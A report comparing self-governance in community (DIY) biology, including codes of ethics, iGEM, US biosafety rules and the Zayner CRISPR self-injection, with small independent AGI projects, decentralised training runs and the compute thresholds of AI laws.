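# Self-governance in community biology and its lessons for small independent AGI projects

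## Community biology and the comparison with small AGI projects

Do-it-yourself biology, or DIYbio, is biology that people do outside universities, companies and government laboratories. Some work at home, and others share a community laboratory open to the public, such as Genspace in New York or BioCurious in California. Since about 2008 they have engineered bacteria, yeast and other organisms, and in several countries they have not needed a licence. This freedom to start an experiment without state approval is called permissionless experimentation.

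Self-governance took the place of a licence. It consists of rules that a community or an industry makes and applies to itself without a legal duty to do so. Amateur biologists wrote codes of ethics, and their laboratories set house rules. A student competition reviewed its entrants' projects, volunteer professionals answered safety questions, and companies that sell DNA checked orders and customers.

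A comparable gap exists in artificial intelligence (AI). The companies that train the most capable models have published safety promises and frameworks, or frontier commitments. Small AGI projects, meaning teams with little money or staff by the industry's standards that say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), have signed none of them. AGI is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work about as well as people, or better. Persuasion, house rules and supplier checks were roughly all that community biology had, and they may be most of what anyone can use to influence such a team. How well they worked in biology, and on whom, is therefore worth examining in some detail.

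### How the movement grew

The amateur movement developed alongside a student competition. In January 2003 students on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed biological devices to make cells blink. In 2004 the course became a summer contest with five teams, the International Genetically Engineered Machine (iGEM) competition. It later left MIT and became an independent non-profit, according to iGEM's *Timeline*. By 2019 iGEM had 353 teams, and the 2025 event in Paris drew more than 400, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *The International Genetically Engineered Machines (iGEM)* (2026).

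Meanwhile a few people had begun to work at home. In 2005 the researcher Rob Carlson described in *Wired* magazine how he had set up a laboratory in his garage with equipment he bought online. Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet (2013), in *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology*, point out that Carlson was far from an amateur, since he had worked closely with the first synthetic biologists, who treat biology as a branch of engineering. The movement's two organisers had similar connections, as Jason Bobe worked for the Harvard bioengineer George Church and Mackenzie Cowell worked for iGEM.

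On 24 May 2008 Bobe and Cowell gathered about 25 people in the back room of a pub in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The group included a dozen graduate students, several software engineers, a few professors and a teenager who had come with his father. According to *About DIYbio.org*, the organisation's own history, Cowell opened by asking, "Can DIYbio.org be the Homebrew Computer Club of biology?" Homebrew was the Californian hobbyists' club where the first Apple computer appeared.

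The recession of that year helped, because shrinking biotechnology companies sold used equipment on eBay at prices hobbyists could afford, and unemployed graduates had time. Groups that had met in kitchens and bars pooled their money and rented rooms. Meyer (2021), in *Biohacking*, dates Genspace, BioCurious and BiologiGaragen in Copenhagen to 2010 and La Paillasse in Paris to 2011. Grushkin and colleagues counted at least 14 community laboratories in Europe and North America in 2013. In September 2020 Meyer found 109 groups on DIYbio.org's list, about half of which had their own laboratory. The list probably overstates the movement's size, because groups become inactive without telling anyone. Montreal's BricoBio closed its space indefinitely in 2022, and Toronto's community seems to have gone dormant.

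In April 2009 the iGEM competition shut out amateur teams, citing safety liability and the lack of a framework for people working outside institutional laboratories. The amateurs responded by setting up a safety working group. iGEM opened a track for community laboratories in 2014.

DIYbio.org organised the meetings that drafted the first codes of ethics in 2011 and helped to launch a volunteer safety service in 2013. Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman (2023) write in *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* that it "essentially ceased operations in 2018". According to the organisation, it launched an open directory that year called DIYbiosphere, which is now its main programme and which it has been overhauling in 2026. The two accounts can both be true, because a directory is useful but does not convene congresses or answer a worried beginner's question, the functions that made DIYbio.org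 something like a centre. Part of the convening passed to the Global Community Bio Summit, which an MIT group first held in 2017.

### Who takes part, and what they make

Most community biologists have some scientific training, contrary to the popular picture of the untrained tinkerer. Eireiner (2025), in *Make your own laboratory*, reports that 92 percent of respondents to a 2021 survey of the community had at least some college-level education, and that 76 percent held a degree in the natural sciences or were studying for one. Respondents were self-selected. Eireiner (2021) posted an open survey link on the DIYbio mailing list, asked readers to pass it on and offered three gift cards as prizes, so the figures probably underrepresent people working alone and out of touch with the community. Still, Grushkin and colleagues had found much the same in 2013 among 359 respondents, of whom 19 percent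 had a doctorate-level degree and 27 percent a master's. Many of these people had presumably learned laboratory habits at a university before they took up community biology, which is a reason to be careful about crediting the movement's own rules for how its members behaved.

The same 2013 survey is the best evidence on where community biologists worked. About 46 percent of respondents used a community laboratory, and 35 percent used a hackerspace, a shared workshop for computing and electronics. At least some of the work of 28 percent took place in an academic, corporate or government laboratory. About a quarter worked at home, but only 8 percent worked exclusively there.

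Much of what community biologists do is genetic engineering. DNA is a long sequence of four chemical letters, and stretches of it called genes carry the instructions for making proteins. Genetic engineering changes that sequence, by adding a gene from elsewhere or altering existing letters, so that the cell makes something new or behaves differently. CRISPR, a technique for altering letters at a chosen spot, has made this cheap. Mehlman and colleagues describe a *New Yorker* writer with almost no experience in genetics who bought a kit for $209 and spent a weekend changing a single letter in the DNA of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which made it resistant to the antibiotic streptomycin. This was less dangerous than it sounds, because bacteria with that resistance are already common in American meat.

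Few amateurs were doing more advanced work a decade ago. In the two years before the 2013 survey, about 45 percent of respondents had added a gene to bacteria and 13 percent had synthesised one. Grushkin and colleagues compare this to a group of computer users of whom fewer than half had ever installed a program and few had written one.

The projects themselves are varied and mostly modest:

- A San Francisco group entered iGEM with yeast engineered to make milk proteins for a vegan cheese.
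- Genspace worked on a biological sensor for pollution in Brooklyn's Gowanus canal.
- The Open Insulin Project, which began in 2015, hopes to sell insulin at $7 a vial, against $175 to $300 for the commercial product.
- OpenPCR is a kit version of the machine that copies DNA. It cost about $600 when professional machines cost more than $2,000.

About 41 percent of respondents to the 2013 survey described their projects as educational, more than chose any other category.

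Laboratories grade their precautions by biosafety level, from 1 to 4. Level 1 is for organisms not known to make healthy adults ill, and people can handle them on an open bench. Level 2 is for moderate hazards, and level 4 is for the deadliest agents. Nearly all amateur work is at level 1. In a 2013 survey, 12 of 210 respondents said they had worked with level 2 organisms in the previous two years. Most of that work used human cell lines, which do not cause disease themselves but can carry human pathogens.

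The worry about community biology has always been more about dual-use work than about projects like vegan cheese. Dual-use work is intended for good but could also be used to cause serious harm. The standard example comes from a university, where the geneticist Eckard Wimmer rebuilt poliovirus in 2002 from gene sequences he had ordered online. The same ability to order DNA makes a canal sensor possible.

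### What "without licensing" means in the United States

American university biologists do need a biosafety committee's approval before starting many experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of biomedical research, attaches its Guidelines on recombinant and synthetic DNA to its grants. An institution that takes the money must register a biosafety committee and report significant accidents and violations within thirty days (NIH, 2026). NIH's *IBC Frequently Asked Questions* (2009) explains that if NIH supports even one project involving such DNA at an institution, every such project there must comply.

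These requirements apply only as a condition of NIH funding. Someone who buys their own yeast and reagents and works at home or in a community laboratory that takes no NIH money has no obligation to NIH, though a city or state can require everyone within its borders to follow the Guidelines.

The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes a mixture of law, guidance and self-governance, with no overarching federal statute on laboratory biosafety that carries enforceable penalties. The partial exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous agents and toxins, regardless of who funds the work.

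Other agencies can mostly act only when there is a product or a sale. The Food and Drug Administration said in 2017 that selling do-it-yourself gene therapy kits for self-administration without its approval is illegal. However, it has no authority over an experimenter who uses nothing that has passed through interstate commerce, and it might need a warrant to inspect a home. The Environmental Protection Agency's rules on engineered microbes address commercial activity, and Mehlman and colleagues cite doubts that the rules cover hobbyists.

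The Department of Agriculture's rules produced the oddest result, because they depend far more on how a plant was engineered than on the plant itself. They cover plants engineered using known plant pests. In 2013 a Californian group raised almost $500,000 from the public to make a glowing plant, and promised seeds to more than 6,000 backers. The group planned to insert the new genes with a gene gun, so the seeds fell outside the rules and could be planted anywhere in the country. The group also planned to send out kits so that backers could add genes of their own. Those kits relied on *Agrobacterium*, a regulated bacterium, so a backer who received one might have needed a federal permit.

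Two federal documents from 2026 do not close the gap. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more harmful. Research institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight. The stated penalty for not doing so is a possible loss of eligibility for federal funds and contracts, which does not threaten someone who never intended to apply for them. According to a footnote, stopping such research at every American entity would require a new statute.

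In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement for the Guidelines. The new policy would also cover natural pathogens and toxins, and would let biosafety committees delegate the review of some low-risk work. It would still bind only institutions that receive NIH money, and would encourage everyone else to follow it. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and the old Guidelines remain in force until NIH finishes the new policy.

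Community biology in the United States operates "without licensing" only in a limited sense. An amateur cannot lawfully keep a listed pathogen or sell an unapproved gene therapy, but an unfunded amateur can engineer a harmless organism without notifying any federal agency or getting its permission. Other countries have different rules, and German law forbids gene editing outside licensed laboratories.

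### The terms on the AI side

A modern AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit the examples or goals its developers have set. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model and train it further for a new purpose.

Some developers keep their weights on their own machines and sell access. Others publish them as open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. Publication is hard to undo because the developer cannot recall the copies.

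Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP, used to train a model. It roughly measures how much effort a developer has put in, and several laws on AI developers use it as a threshold. It is less informative about a small team than about a large company, because a small team can start from someone else's open weights. The team then benefits from an expensive training run and pays only for its own additions, much as an amateur biologist who buys a bankrupt company's machine on eBay benefits from some of what the company spent.

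### Why compare the two

DIYbio took its model from computing in the first place, as Cowell's question in the pub shows. Several of its groups started inside hackerspaces, and Meyer traces its ideals of openness, access, sharing and decentralisation to the computer hackers who ran them. (The hosts were not always grateful. At Noisebridge in San Francisco they complained about the smell.)

Community biology resembles a small AGI project that has a thin budget, publishes what it makes and regards the large laboratories as part of the problem. Its groups are small and have very little money. BioCurious started with $35,000 from a crowdfunding site, and the organisers Eireiner interviewed in Canada, Britain and Germany described scarce funds, overburdened leaders and too few people to train newcomers. Its members also believe in openness. On a five-point scale from complete privacy to complete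 transparency, 73 percent of the 2013 respondents put themselves at 4 or 5. Much of the movement also defines itself against established research institutions.

Distrust of institutions did not always extend to the state. In 2013, 75 percent of respondents opposed more government oversight then, but 43 percent thought there should be some in future. Most of Eireiner's German interviewees were content with strict rules on genetic modification, and one asked Eireiner for a contact at a ministry. We can't safely assume the same of people whose founding purpose is to build AGI outside the large companies. An AGI project also aims, by definition, to build a very powerful system, whereas hardly any community biologists set out to make the most powerful organism possible.

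The main doubt about the comparison is that community biology may have stayed safe because living organisms are slow and hard to work with, with little help from its norms. Software is different, since anyone can copy it perfectly in minutes.

### Four questions for every mechanism

A code of ethics and a supplier's check on DNA orders have little in common, and some common test is necessary before anyone can rank them. Four questions do most of the work:

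1. Must the team pass through it?
2. Can the team afford it?
3. Does it fit the team's beliefs?
4. Does it act before harm is done?

The second question covers the time and expertise a mechanism requires as well as its price, since a free form that only a trained safety officer can fill in is a heavy burden for three people in a garage. The third question matters most where the answer to the first is no. If a team can avoid a mechanism, it will take part only out of conviction, and people who believe in openness will react very differently to a demand for secrecy than to a request to publish their plans. The fourth question distinguishes a project review from public criticism after the fact, although the prospect of such criticism may deter some people.

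The first question is based on the idea of reach, which is the share of projects that would encounter a mechanism without looking for it. Even an excellent mechanism can have almost no reach, as iGEM shows. Every team that enters the competition has to deal with its rules, but entry is voluntary and few community laboratories have entered. Meyer lists six such teams in 2014, four in each of the next two years, three in 2017, one in 2018 and two in 2019. The two teams in 2019 equal about 2 percent of the 109 groups on DIYbio.org's list a year later, or 4 percent of the listed groups that had a laboratory. This is only a rough measure of reach because it counts groups rather than projects, but no plausible correction would make the share large.

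## Small AGI projects and the rules that miss them

Small AGI projects are hard to count, and the last thorough attempt dates from 2020. Unlike Genspace, which has an address and is listed on DIYbio.org, a small AGI project may have no premises or members. It also buys only what thousands of ordinary software firms buy.

### The 2020 survey

In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) tried to list every active AGI project in the world using only published information. Working for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, they started from the 45 projects that Baum (2017) had found in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. They read the field's journal and conference proceedings and searched Google, the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing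 site GitHub. They counted a project as active if it had shown any public sign of activity since the start of 2018.

They found 72 projects, led from 23 countries and present in 37. More than half were at least partly in private companies, 15 were at least partly in universities, and seven belonged to no institution. The list included OpenAI and DeepMind, but 30 projects were "small", meaning they had roughly five full-time people or fewer. Some looked like one person's hobby. Thirty-three projects published code, five more would send it on request, and 34 offered none.

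On safety, 18 projects had some dedicated effort, 12 acknowledged the issue without working on it, and four dismissed it. The researchers found no statement on safety from the other 38. Two companies, Monad and Susaro, acknowledged the risks but thought them implausible if AGI is built correctly. The 38 silent projects could include small teams that had thought hard about safety but never written it down, so the survey may overstate the neglect. Still, outsiders can't challenge or improve an unpublished safety plan.

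The number of projects found depends heavily on how thoroughly people search. Of the 39 projects that were new to the 2020 list, 24 already existed in 2017, and two-thirds turned up only because Fitzgerald and colleagues had added new places to search. Most of the new projects were small, and they tended to have fewer links to other projects through shared staff or joint work. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to rely on reputation, because the teams that are hardest to find also seem to have the fewest colleagues who could disapprove of their work.

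The survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues left out teams that worked only on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, unless the team said it was trying to build AGI. There were too many of these teams to examine one by one, and experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. That exclusion is now outdated because deep learning underlies all the leading models, and a new survey would have to deal with the teams the old one left out.

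Nobody appears to have repeated the count, and the more recent figures measure other things:

- Willison (2026), in *Open Source AI Gap Map*, describes an index of open-source AI with 421 products from 228 organisations, plus about 24,400 items that its makers had not yet sorted.
- *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) found 456 projects on GitHub, all created after April 2025, in the single niche that combines cryptocurrency with AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks.
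- *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) examined 70 public agent systems and found that most were community-led.

Very few of these people would say they are building AGI. But the figures suggest that there are far more small open projects than in 2020, and that 72 would be a poor estimate of the number today.

### Current projects

Ben Goertzel has led the annual AGI research conference since 2006, and in 2017 he founded SingularityNET, which builds decentralised infrastructure for AGI. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* (May 2026), he appealed for people to join a new organisation. (BGI stands for beneficial general intelligence.) A foundation would hold the open-source code and the mission under governance that nobody could revoke. A separate commercial arm would earn money through joint ventures in fields such as medicine and robotics. His design combines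 language models with a shared store of knowledge, a logical reasoning engine and a memory that persists between tasks.

Goertzel thinks human-level AGI could emerge within 12 to 18 months, though he says it could easily take 36 to 48. At the time of the appeal, the operating organisation did not exist. The appeal sought business operators, researchers, infrastructure builders and investors, but did not mention anyone whose job would be to test the system for danger. Goertzel also argued that making language models larger had largely stopped paying off, but the models released since then are evidence against that argument.

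Nous Research began in 2022 as an online community of open-source developers and became a company the next year, according to 茄子 (2026) in *5.1亿！Hermes开发商被曝新融资，估值冲上百亿*. Its stated mission is "creating and proliferating open source language models" and supporting their "unrestricted availability and use". Its Psyche network trains models on machines in many places, and the company's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the runs as coordinated by contracts on a blockchain "with no human intermediary". Its best-known product is Hermes, an open-source agent released in February 2026. Dina (2026), in *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*, reports that people have cloned Hermes more than 24 million times, by the company's count.

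OpenClaw shows how widely one person's code can spread. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, put the first version of this agent online in November 2025 and joined OpenAI the following February. By then others were already building on it. Nvidia has made a business platform from it, and Goertzel's colleagues have built a related program called OmegaClaw. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) lists 70 open agent projects, and at least ten have "claw" in their names, though the name doesn't prove that they descend from OpenClaw. Steinberger was not trying to build AGI, so OpenClaw falls outside this report's definition of a small AGI project. It is still relevant because, before the copies spread, the only norms that could have applied were whatever norms Steinberger held at the start.

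### Training a model with strangers

Some groups now train large models on machines owned by many people. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates, and a home internet connection is far too slow for that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that the simplest method would take 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek v3 over typical home connections. The solution is to have each machine work alone for a while and then send a heavily compressed summary of its changes.

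Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used this approach to train a model with 72 billion weights. Each participant took 30 training steps alone, then sent an update compressed more than 146-fold. The finished model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, an older model that Meta had trained in a conventional data centre and released in 2023. Anyone could join the run, but the organisers expected each participant to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which is well beyond a hobbyist's budget.

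The hardware requirement fell quickly. *Agora* (2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a smaller model trained over 40 days in mid-2026 on 330 contributed machines, most of which had consumer chips. Each participant held one slice of the model, and nobody had all of it.

The organisers of both runs call them "permissionless", meaning that contributors need no approval from the organisers, whereas community biologists worked without approval from the state. The Covenant run still had many rules. A program called a validator scored the updates that participants sent in and chose which to use. It gave an update a negative score if it did not improve the model more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data, since that suggested copying. Contributors could not avoid this form of self-governance, and it seems to have worked. The checks covered only whether people had done the computing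 honestly, not what the finished model might be able to do.

### Separating the small from the well-funded

"Small" is a flattering word in this field, and companies keep using it after it stops being true. Prime Intellect's *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* describes "a small team racing the most well-funded closed labs in the world". The same announcement puts the company's total funding at over $150 million and its annualised revenue at over $100 million. Early in 2025, its total funding was just over $20 million, according to Prime Intellect's *$15M to Build The Open Superintelligence Stack* (2025). Nous has changed as much. It raised $90 million in October 2026, and Dina cites a reported valuation of $1.5 billion.

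Another group of start-ups has far more money. According to FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, Safe Superintelligence has raised about $8 billion and has a staff of around 50. Reflection AI has raised about $4.6 billion and rents computing power for $150 million a month. A definition based on money would separate Safe Superintelligence from Featherless AI, a 30-person company that hosts open models and raised $20 million in April 2026, but a definition based on headcount would put them close together.

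The truly small teams are new organisations like OpenBGI, the GitHub hobbyists in the 2020 survey, and perhaps a few grantees of groups such as the Sentient Foundation. They have little to lose financially and no compliance staff. They also may not stay small. Nous grew from an online community to a billion-dollar company in about three years, so a norm the community adopted in 2022 could have shaped a company that now has millions of users. Community biology has had no comparable growth.

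### The argument for open, dispersed AGI

People in these projects have reasons for working as they do, and a safety mechanism that ignores those reasons will win little support from them. Goertzel's central claim, about ownership, is that "AGI should be developed freely and openly like Linux and the Internet." He adds that nobody should trust any single party, himself included, with the first human-level machine. He argues that if one faction can capture AGI, one very probably will. His main example is OpenAI, which started as a non-profit and then created a profit-making arm. In his view, founders' promises do not survive years of pressure from investors, so the organisation's structure has to protect against capture.

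Eugene Cheah, who runs Featherless AI, told the interviewer Stan in *How small can we go?* that he does not want "another billionaire or trillionaire deciding which AI model you're allowed to use". With an open model, a customer who is cut off can download the weights and run them elsewhere. Cheah also talks about his grandmother in Southeast Asia, who speaks seven languages, none of them English or Chinese, and would need a model adapted to those languages.

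Goertzel also argues on commercial grounds that governments and regulated industries will hesitate to depend on a system that they cannot inspect or that a board could redirect overnight.

These are serious arguments. Even *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), which is mainly about the problems that dispersed training creates for regulators, counts a lower risk of harmful concentrations of power among the benefits of such training. The arguments are weaker if the technology itself is dangerous, because dispersing it to protect the public from one bad owner also makes it available to every bad user. Goertzel concedes that openness has risks and says that "a rational analysis pretty quickly indicates" that secretive companies in an arms race are worse, but his appeal does not include the analysis. The case for dispersal depends largely on whether the greater danger is a few people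 controlling AGI or a great many people having it. People who are more afraid of control by a few will see a proposal to restrict access as part of the problem.

Irrevocable governance would stop an investor from closing the code for profit, but it might also stop the foundation from withholding a version that turned out to be dangerous.

Some people who hold these beliefs also object to limits built into the model. Large companies present refusals as a safeguard, but Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* promotes its model by claiming the best result of any popular model on RefusalBench, a test that gives higher scores to models that decline fewer requests.

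### What the laws cover

Lawmakers have concentrated on large developers. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggested in 2020 that policymaking might benefit from this focus because projects differed so widely in size.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it judges the model equally capable. Other general-purpose models carry much lighter duties, none of which is a safety test. Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than about 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. A developer that releases such a model for free under an open-source licence must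 have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but is exempt from most of the documentation requirements.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations. All of them must report critical safety incidents and publish some information about each new model. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write and publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and, after amendments agreed at signing, uses much the same definitions. FutureSearch notes that Safe Superintelligence deliberately ships no products, so it presumably has very little revenue. Because of the revenue test, it could train a model above California's compute threshold without having to publish a safety framework.

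The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and does not bind teams that have not signed it. Reuters reported that month, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

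Members of Congress have put forward three larger proposals, none of which had become law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act as attempts to oversee frontier AI through a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. The three bills would probably not cover a small team as long as "frontier" refers to the scale of training, but they could cover a team with a strong enough model if the final definitions refer to what a model can do.

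The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent systems and others with certain "precursor" traits. Because the ban is based on a system's traits, it could apply to three people working in a garage as easily as to Google, although enforcing it would still require finding them.

### What a million dollars buys

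A small team sits far below the thresholds. If chips rent for $2 an hour each, $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours, or about 700 chips for a month. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice, those 1.8 × 10^9 seconds of chip time yield about 7 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Threshold | What happens above it | Cost to reach it | What $1 million buys |
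|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU guidelines treat the model as general-purpose | $140,000 | 7 times the threshold |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU law presumes systemic risk | $14 million | 7% of the threshold |
| 10^26 FLOP | SB 53 and the RAISE Act can apply | $140 million | 0.7% of the threshold |

Even if the shortage of computing power that Cheah spoke of in 2026 pushed the rate to $4 an hour, a million dollars would buy half as much computing and the team would stay in the same row of the table. To reach 10^25 FLOP with a million dollars, the team would have to rent chips at about 14 cents an hour.

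The decentralised runs fall in the same range. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token, where a token is a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Covenant-72B had 72 billion weights and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so it needed roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about $660,000 at the prices above. Pluralis-8B needed about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or around $36,000.

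These runs may not stay so far below the thresholds. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest used about a thousandth of the compute of the leading companies' models, but found that their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. At that pace, a successor to Covenant-72B would pass the European threshold in the spring of 2027 and the American ones around the end of that year. I would not put much weight on those dates, because the growth began from almost nothing and depends on persuading people to lend expensive machines. Epoch AI estimates that a run with the peak computing power of Folding@home, the volunteer project that simulates proteins, would reach about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days. That would exceed the European threshold, and it would be hard to say which of the thousands of contributors the law should treat as the developer.

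*Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that dispersed training also makes a run harder to detect and shut down. According to the paper, some other policy tools, such as export controls on chips, would still work.

### Why training compute understates a small team

All these figures assume that the team trains a model from scratch, which hardly any small team needs to do. Hermes 4.3 began as an open model with 36 billion weights from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Nous then trained it further on 24 groups of machines linked over the internet. Prime Intellect's Intellect-3 also came from further training of an existing model, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it has more than 100 billion weights.

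The further training can be cheap. Lidin and colleagues turned their raw model into a chat assistant by training it on about 15 billion tokens, little more than 1 percent of the number used in the original training. At the prices above, someone who downloaded the raw model and did only that last step would spend roughly $9,000 on computing. Building a new ability into a model usually costs more.

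The laws mostly don't cover this inheritance. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a base model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, that much compute costs about $1.4 million. California's definition of a frontier developer also depends on how much compute the developer itself has used. There is a reasonable case for both rules, since regulators have little reason to supervise everyone who adapts a model to answer customers' emails. But the rules can also exclude a team that has a very capable system, because the team itself used almost no training compute.

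How capable a small AGI project's system can be depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity, where misuse is a particular worry, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. The true gap is probably wider, because benchmarks can overstate a model's abilities and companies keep stronger models unreleased. Even so, a safeguard that a large company adds to its own model may protect the public for only a few months before someone can download a similarly capable model without it.

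Running such a model is affordable too. Featherless AI offers a dedicated machine running GLM 5.2, an open model that Cheah describes as close to frontier quality, from about $7,500 a month. At that price, a million dollars would pay for about eleven years. Nobody is required to ask what the machine is for, though the cloud company or model host may choose to check.

Agents reduce spending on staff, the other main expense. A good agent can now complete programming work that would take a skilled engineer a day or more, and a small team can run several at once. Hermes runs on an ordinary computer, stores information about its projects and writes reusable instructions for itself as it works. Prime Intellect plans to automate AI research itself. Cheah expects to see companies with fewer than 50 staff worth more than $10 billion, though he says this may need better AI than today's. Headcount is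 now a much less reliable guide to what a project can achieve than it was in 2020, when Fitzgerald and colleagues used it as a rough proxy and warned that it might mislead.

Cheah goes further. He thinks the world may already have enough chips for AGI and that it still needs a better design, perhaps one with as few as 200 million weights. Nobody has shown that a model this small could be generally intelligent, and large models have done better over the past decade. But training a model of that size on a trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP and cost less than $2,000. If Cheah is even roughly right, any training-compute threshold low enough to cover the team that found the design would also cover many students.

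## Codes of ethics and community disapproval

A code of ethics is the easiest substitute for law where none applies. A community can write one in a weekend, and a team of three can adopt it without hiring anybody. Community biologists wrote theirs in 2011, when the movement was about three years old, and relied on disapproval to enforce it.

### What the codes contain

In 2011, DIYbio.org convened two congresses. In May, delegates from Denmark, England, France, Germany and Ireland met at the London School of Economics. In July, North American groups, including Genspace and BioCurious, met in San Francisco. Each congress drafted a short code of ethics, and DIYbio's *Code of Ethics* (2011) reproduces both drafts.

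The drafts share five principles: open access, transparency, education, safety and peaceful purposes. The North Americans added respect for the environment and a defence of their hobby: "Tinkering with biology leads to insight; insight leads to innovation." The Europeans were more cautious, adding modesty ("Know you don't know everything"), honest answers to other people's concerns, respect for living systems and responsibility towards them, and accountability. Only the European draft commits anyone to "upholding this code".

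The two drafts have the same safety clause, which reads in full, "Adopt safe practices." It doesn't specify which practices, for which organisms, or who decides, so almost anyone could sign it in good conscience, even someone with very low safety standards. The vagueness probably made agreement easier among people who worked under quite different national laws, but it also meant that nobody could point to a breach.

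Nobody has formally revised either draft. Both predate the use of CRISPR for gene editing, which researchers first demonstrated in 2012. DIYbio.org now presents them as founding documents for groups to adapt as they like.

The next attempt came in October 2019, at the third Global Community Bio Summit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants agreed by consensus on twelve principles, which appear in the summit's *Community Ethics* (2019) with questions under each. Under safety, the first is "How do we embrace safe practices within unconventional contexts?" Another question concerns how to support openness while keeping its risks in mind, a tension missing from the 2011 drafts. Under accountability, the participants wrote "How will we hold each other accountable?" but did not give an answer.

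There is a case for writing ethics guidance as questions, as the 2019 document does. In *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio*, a study of 88 groups' websites, Erikainen (2022) argues that ethics based on general principles is poorly suited to local circumstances, and that community biologists sometimes openly reject the norms of research institutions. Groups in Lagos and Berlin can discuss the same question and each reach an answer that suits them. But nobody can violate a question, so the 2019 document is even harder to enforce than the codes it followed.

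### Zayner's injection

Professional bodies can threaten a member's status. EBRC's *Statement of Ethics in Engineering Biology Research*, written for a mostly academic and industrial membership, makes compliance a condition of remaining in good standing. The DIYbio codes list no penalty. According to Mehlman and colleagues, the community can only criticise people on social media and bar them from laboratories and conferences. Two well-documented cases show how much effect this loss of standing could have.

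Josiah Zayner, now known as Jo, has a doctorate in biochemistry and biophysics and runs The Odin, the company that sold the *New Yorker* writer her CRISPR kit. Zayner drew early criticism from inside the movement. In Popular Science's *Is DIY Kitchen CRISPR A Class Issue?*, published in May 2016, Tom Burkett, the founder of a Baltimore community laboratory, accused Zayner of "being cavalier about his safety practices". Burkett warned that the example could get someone hurt and bring regulation that limited everyone's access. Zayner answered that the bacteria and yeast involved were considered safe and were exempt from NIH's guidelines.

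In October 2017 Zayner went much further, injecting one arm with DNA carrying the instructions for CRISPR. Zayner did this on a livestream at a synthetic biology industry conference, while drinking Scotch. The aim was to disable the gene for myostatin, a protein that limits muscle growth, but Zayner conceded during the stream that it was unlikely to work.

The community's response was mixed. In a thread on the DIYbio mailing list, *"DIY Human CRISPR" by Josiah Zayner* (2017), one member offered to help fund the work. Another admired Zayner's directness but wanted people to reserve genome-editing self-experiments for serious or fatal illnesses.

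Four months later Zayner had serious regrets, telling Zhang (2018) in *A Biohacker Regrets Publicly Injecting Himself With CRISPR*, "Honestly, I kind of blame myself." Zayner said others were trying to outdo one another and "somebody is going to end up hurt eventually". Zhang attributes the change partly to the backlash and partly to the birth of a child. Zayner also reported turning down requests to repeat the injection on camera, so disapproval may have prevented a second public injection.

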